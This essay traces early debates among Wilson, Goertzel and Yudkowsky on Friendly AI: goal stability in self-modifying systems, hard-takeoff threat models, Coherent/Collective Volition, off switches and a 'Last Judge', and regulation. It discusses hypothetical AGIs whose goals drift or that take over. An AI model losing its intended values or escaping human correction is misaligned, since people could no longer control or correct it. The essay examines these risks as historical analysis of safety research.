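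Teaching an AI better values would not have satisfied Wilson either, because he would still have wanted to know what kept those values in place when the AI rewrote itself. Goertzel had written about what an AI should value since at least *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel 2004), which has a section on "Joyously Growing, Volition-Respecting AI". In his twelve points, Wilson mentions "joy, choice and growth", clearly Goertzel's idea, as one proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at.

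Goertzel also took this question seriously. In a blog post about his paper on whether self-modifying systems keep their goals, he said that he "certainly didn't answer the question" (Goertzel, 2008). He warned readers not to be fooled by the mathematics, which he had used to state his ideas clearly but which proved nothing.

### Goertzel's case against waiting for a proof

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they would "love to be proven wrong", but they didn't think anyone could guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to define human morality formally. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, without a complete theory of physics to base it on.

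Wilson avoided some of these difficulties by asking only for a proof that the AI's goals stay within bounds. But designers still have to define the bounds, and Wilson accepted that describing and verifying some of what people want from a Friendly AI would require more theory.

Goertzel also doubted that probability theory deserved the central place Wilson gave it. One well-known argument for using it starts from Cox's axioms, a set of rules for consistent reasoning under uncertainty. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel objects that one of these rules requires that different routes to a conclusion give the same estimate. For example, an AI that calculates the chance of a flood in two ways from the same data must get the same answer both times. He thought only a mind with unlimited computing power could always do this.

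Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, replied that probability theory is an ideal that limited minds can approximate. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as a guide to good thinking, but Wilson's AI had to obey the theory's constraints every time, so an approximation that was usually close could still invalidate a proof. He would have needed approximations with proven limits on their errors.

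Goertzel's best-known attack on the institute's position, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, appeared in October 2010. Goertzel (2010) complained that he couldn't find a clear statement of the argument he wanted to criticise, so he put one together himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, which will then probably produce a superhuman mind that doesn't keep people happy or keep them around, because human values are complex and fragile and the vast majority of possible minds don't fit them. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

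Wilson argued from weaker premises. He needed to show only that an AI's goals are likely to drift as it rewrites itself unless something strongly constrains them. He thought AGI was dangerous even without a hard takeoff, and he didn't have to treat the first AGI as a random pick from all possible minds. Goertzel's teaching programme is a good reply to the worry about random minds, since a carefully taught AI isn't a random pick, but it's a weaker reply to Wilson because an AI that starts with good values can still lose them.

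In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted more of Goertzel's essay. Goertzel expected useful systems to have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability", and wanted researchers to study the ethics of early AGIs through scientific observation. Hanson doubted both sides. He thought it unlikely that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month, and saw only a remote chance that a provably Friendly design would restrain it if it did.

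People could learn a lot by observing an early AGI, but Wilson would object that tests of one version reveal little about a version that has since rewritten itself. This matters more the faster the AGI improves. If it improves slowly, people can test each version before allowing the next, and Goertzel's plan gives them many chances to notice that the AGI's goals are changing. In a hard takeoff, they might get one chance or none. Wilson expected his own kind of AGI to take off fast, so he needed a proof more than Goertzel did.

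Wilson and Goertzel also disagreed about what to do first. Goertzel and Pitt recommended developing advanced AGI "sooner not later", before better technology let people with little interest in ethics build it by brute force. Wilson shared that fear, but wanted researchers to try very hard to make verification work before they gave up on it. Building AGI early, as Goertzel recommended, makes sense only if the first systems are weak enough for people to survive the systems' mistakes.

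## Where did Wilson agree and disagree with Yudkowsky?

Wilson agreed with Yudkowsky that designers should be able to verify that an AGI's goals will stay stable, but he doubted Yudkowsky's account of what those goals should be. In September 2005 he called Yudkowsky's work on structural verification "very important" and, as far as he could see, valid. He was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendliness content, the goals a Friendly AI should have. He also wished Yudkowsky would publish more, but he said the same of most AGI researchers, including himself.

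Wilson separated the choice of an AI's goals from the problem of verifying that those goals stay stable, so somebody could prefer hedonism to Collective Volition and still agree with Yudkowsky about how to keep goals stable. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) instead divided the work into three problems. The first is to keep a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought was relatively straightforward in theory. The second is to choose something nice for the AI to do. The third, which he called the hard part, is to specify the goal in a way that doesn't wipe out humanity.

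Yudkowsky's example was an AI trained to make people smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its goal could be perfectly stable and its programmers could mean well, but they would have given it a different goal from the one they intended. This mistake doesn't clearly fall under either of Wilson's two subjects.

Wilson's other complaint was that neither Yudkowsky nor the Singularity Institute had done much to find out whether a verifiable AGI could run on real computers. He said this was the main reason he was working on the question himself. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers should first work out how to build such a system in principle, and that they had to convince people it was desirable and possible before arguing about contemporary hardware.

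### How Collective Volition would work

Yudkowsky announced the proposal in June 2004. In *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence), he would assume "the entire human species is okay with this".

The proposal starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

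The AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that this reason is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve, and that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition.

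Yudkowsky used three measures of how reliable such an estimate could be. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. If the distance were long, they would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

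The AI then looks for wishes on which people's volitions agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem alone and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

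Finally, the AI would work out what humanity wants to replace the programmers' version with. Yudkowsky called that version an "initial dynamic", which only had to work well enough to find its replacement. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating people's wishes, a constitution or something else. Two days after writing the paper, he decided that his rules about agreement might make the initial dynamic too hard to replace, so he no longer treated them as essential. He added that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

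### What the extrapolation might lose

Wilson saw some merit in Collective Volition. In an October 2004 SL4 message, he wrote that it might let designers start with a working definition of what makes a mind morally valuable, whereas the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* would require them to define this "very, perhaps impossibly specifically". He also rejected the attitude of creating a Singularity to see what happens. He thought the people likely to influence humanity's fate had to agree on which futures they preferred and find a practical way to verify their choices. He called "Goertzel-style" experimental recklessness "unforgivable", a much harsher judgment than the faint praise he gave Goertzel on the AGIRI list.

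His objection was about what it means to be fully informed. If an issue is too complex for you to work out, something more intelligent has to explain it to you or, if you couldn't understand the explanation, form an opinion for you from your preferences. In Collective Volition, a smarter version of you does this. Wilson feared that making you smarter might destroy something you would have considered important if you had known about it. You can't foresee this loss, and the smarter version doesn't tell you about it.

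Wilson was thinking mainly of subjective experience. He had once believed that somebody could extract all of a person's implicit goals and preserve them in a perfectly rational mind. He had given this up because human subjectivity isn't consistent, so any goal system that preserved it would need all the complexity of the original. Yudkowsky also recognised that people don't fit a tidy model, and wrote three weeks later that Collective Volition had to approximate a general decision system without assuming that it obeyed the rules of expected utility.

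Sebastian Hagen's wish to become an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind shows how the loss could happen. Wilson pointed out that Hagen might mean he would simply stop wanting leisure, which would change his goals, or that he would remove his subjective experience, which would change the way he reasons.

Suppose the AI extrapolates Hagen, who wants more intelligence so that he can find out what has objective moral relevance. It models a smarter Hagen, then a more efficient one, then one closer to the person he wishes to be. Each change seems sensible to the Hagen before it, but one of them removes his subjective experience. The final Hagen has no regrets, because he no longer has whatever made the experience matter to him. Today's Hagen can't help either, since he admits he has no clear ideas about consciousness. The AI then treats the final Hagen's wishes as Hagen's own.

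Yudkowsky's design offers some protection. Hagen is one person among billions, so his wish would count for little unless extrapolation changed most people in the same way. The AI would also be reluctant to act on wishes that people today couldn't understand. But Wilson had found a real gap, because Yudkowsky relied heavily on future selves to warn against anything they would regret, and this fails if the extrapolation removes the capacity for regret.

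Wilson proposed that the AI running the process interact with the extrapolated people as a "neutral party" and look for breaks of this kind. He admitted that this would make another problem harder. If the extrapolated people knew they were in a simulation, that knowledge mustn't affect the result, and the AI's questions might reveal the simulation to them. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid detailed simulations altogether. His AI might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, without modelling anyone closely enough to create a new person. There would then be no simulated people to discover the simulation, but Yudkowsky worried that restricting the AI to models without sentience could bias its predictions. This bias would be a particular problem because the AI would be using those models to decide whether sentience matters.

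A neutral party also needs some standard to judge by. In June 2004 Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the Friendly AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". Such an AI has no independent standard for what people should keep. Its designers could tell it that subjective experience must survive, but then they would be deciding part of the answer themselves. Wilson seemed willing to do this, since he wanted his limits on removing one's own subjectivity to apply within the simulation too.

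### Should the programmers look at the result?

Wilson also doubted that programmers could treat the extrapolation as a black box and leave it alone for ethical reasons. He expected the AI to need "a lot of trial runs and programmer feedback", which would unavoidably give programmers a glimpse of possible futures.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for not letting programmers steer the future. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. He also thought that they would get morality wrong, and asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He thought it would be useless to tell them to adopt his values, but he could advise them to distrust their present opinions, work out what they would think if they were wiser, and include all of humanity. He reasoned that he should follow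 the same advice.

Yudkowsky thought a short list of moral principles would fail even if the AI followed it, because people have hundreds of drives and an AI with rough copies of ten would disregard the rest. He repeated the point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, saying that programmers should not build an AI around "a bag of things" they think are good.

Yudkowsky accepted that this policy could have terrible results. If only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, which he called "a real possibility". He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Wilson's protection for subjective experience is the sort of right Yudkowsky wanted to leave out.

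Yudkowsky also worried that people who saw the future would reject it for bad reasons. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that.

Yudkowsky's black box gave the programmers more control than Wilson's description suggests. They could spend years adjusting the initial dynamic before running it, and they could switch it off at any time before the final decision to set it irrevocably in motion. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

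If the answer was no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which he said would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A free choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a free choice among *n* of them is log₂(*n*) bits, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and a thousand would give about ten. If Wilson's trial runs numbered in the thousands, the programmers could have far more influence than Yudkowsky wanted.

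The programmers would gain that influence only by choosing results they liked. Fixing a bug wouldn't give it to them, but when nobody knows what humanity would want, a bug and an unwelcome answer can look the same. The programmers could test the AI on easy cases, such as which box Fred wants, but they would learn little about how it handles wishes that people today can't understand. Wilson was probably right that they would have to look at the results, and Yudkowsky had good reason to fear that they would then choose the ones they liked.

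A few searches of the SL4 archive found no direct reply from Yudkowsky to Wilson's objections. Yudkowsky did try to limit discussion of what Collective Volition would produce. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about it on SL4 must donate to the institute, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for "a free pass until the Singularity". Pointing out problems, as Wilson had done, remained free.

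Other critics also wanted people to take a larger part in the process. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) suggested that people study the results of each extrapolation together before an AI extrapolates their wishes again. This would give everyone the glimpse of the future that Wilson thought programmers needed. Goertzel said he offered the idea mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement". Yudkowsky had already argued against an AI that displays its reasoning to humanity, because he thought people should invent their own philosophies and might lose the ability to do so if they could ask the AI instead.

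Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a superintelligence to keep interacting with people as it learned what made them happy. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he objected that Yudkowsky's AI would compute a "final" answer in advance. This was a little unfair, because Yudkowsky meant the first answer to be replaceable. Hibbard's stronger point was that people's volitions might never converge. If they didn't, Yudkowsky's AI would shut down safely, but nothing would stop somebody else from building a different one. This should have worried Wilson too, since he expected building an AGI to keep getting easier.

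### Wilson's later view of the institute

Several years later, Starglider's FAQ gave a less flattering picture of Yudkowsky. Starglider thought Yudkowsky worked in such an "isolated bubble" that he could easily convince himself he was better than everyone he knew at everything. Starglider recalled many arguments at the institute about whether real-world experience was valuable. He said it often was, while Yudkowsky thought a higher IQ always trumped it. This is only Starglider's account, and he was defending the kind of experience he was getting at his own company. He also said his jokes about AI used to annoy Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky's paper on Collective Volition includes a joke about a tentacle monster.

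In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he turned away from what other projects were doing. In late 2002 he realised that his early AI proposals would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out, and he concluded that he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build an AGI. In the comments, he says that researchers can't see what the problem demands until they stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure. His past failures had raised his standards so far that he hadn't yet written any code.

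One reader, evidently Shane Legg (who later co-founded DeepMind), replied that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design "will probably miss some important things". Wilson's view was between these positions, as he was looking for a practical design that would satisfy the theory.

Starglider was also wary of how AI projects raised money. He thought the field needed investment "quite badly", but that almost everyone asking for it was either irrelevant or doing something horribly unsafe. Donors could therefore make things worse, for example by funding genetic programming. He said a company should offer shares or products, while donors could judge a charity only by its publications and demonstrations. He therefore minded that the institute had so few of them.

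Yudkowsky planned to attract "highly rational people" to the institute by writing a book on rationality. Wilson could see the logic but found the plan "a bit dubious".

### Regulation

Wilson and Yudkowsky agreed about regulation, at least when Wilson wrote the FAQ as Starglider. When asked whether he had ever warned politicians about unfriendly AI, he replied that he and Yudkowsky both thought this would be "worse than useless". He doubted that politicians would listen, and expected those who did to misunderstand the problem and pass bad rules. He thought the rules would never be global, and suspected that they would shut down more of the safer projects than the dangerous ones. He added that a ban might even make AI more attractive and credible to young people, who would assume that anything the government feared must be serious.

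Hibbard had argued against the institute's position for years. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) quotes Hibbard's complaint that the institute made a "fundamental error" by failing to recognise the importance of politics in creating safe AI.

Yudkowsky has since changed his mind and called for an international ban on building superhuman AI. One of Starglider's objections is now weaker, because he assumed a researcher needed only a PC and a good library. The most capable systems now depend on huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. His doubt that enough countries would ever agree to the same rules is harder to answer.
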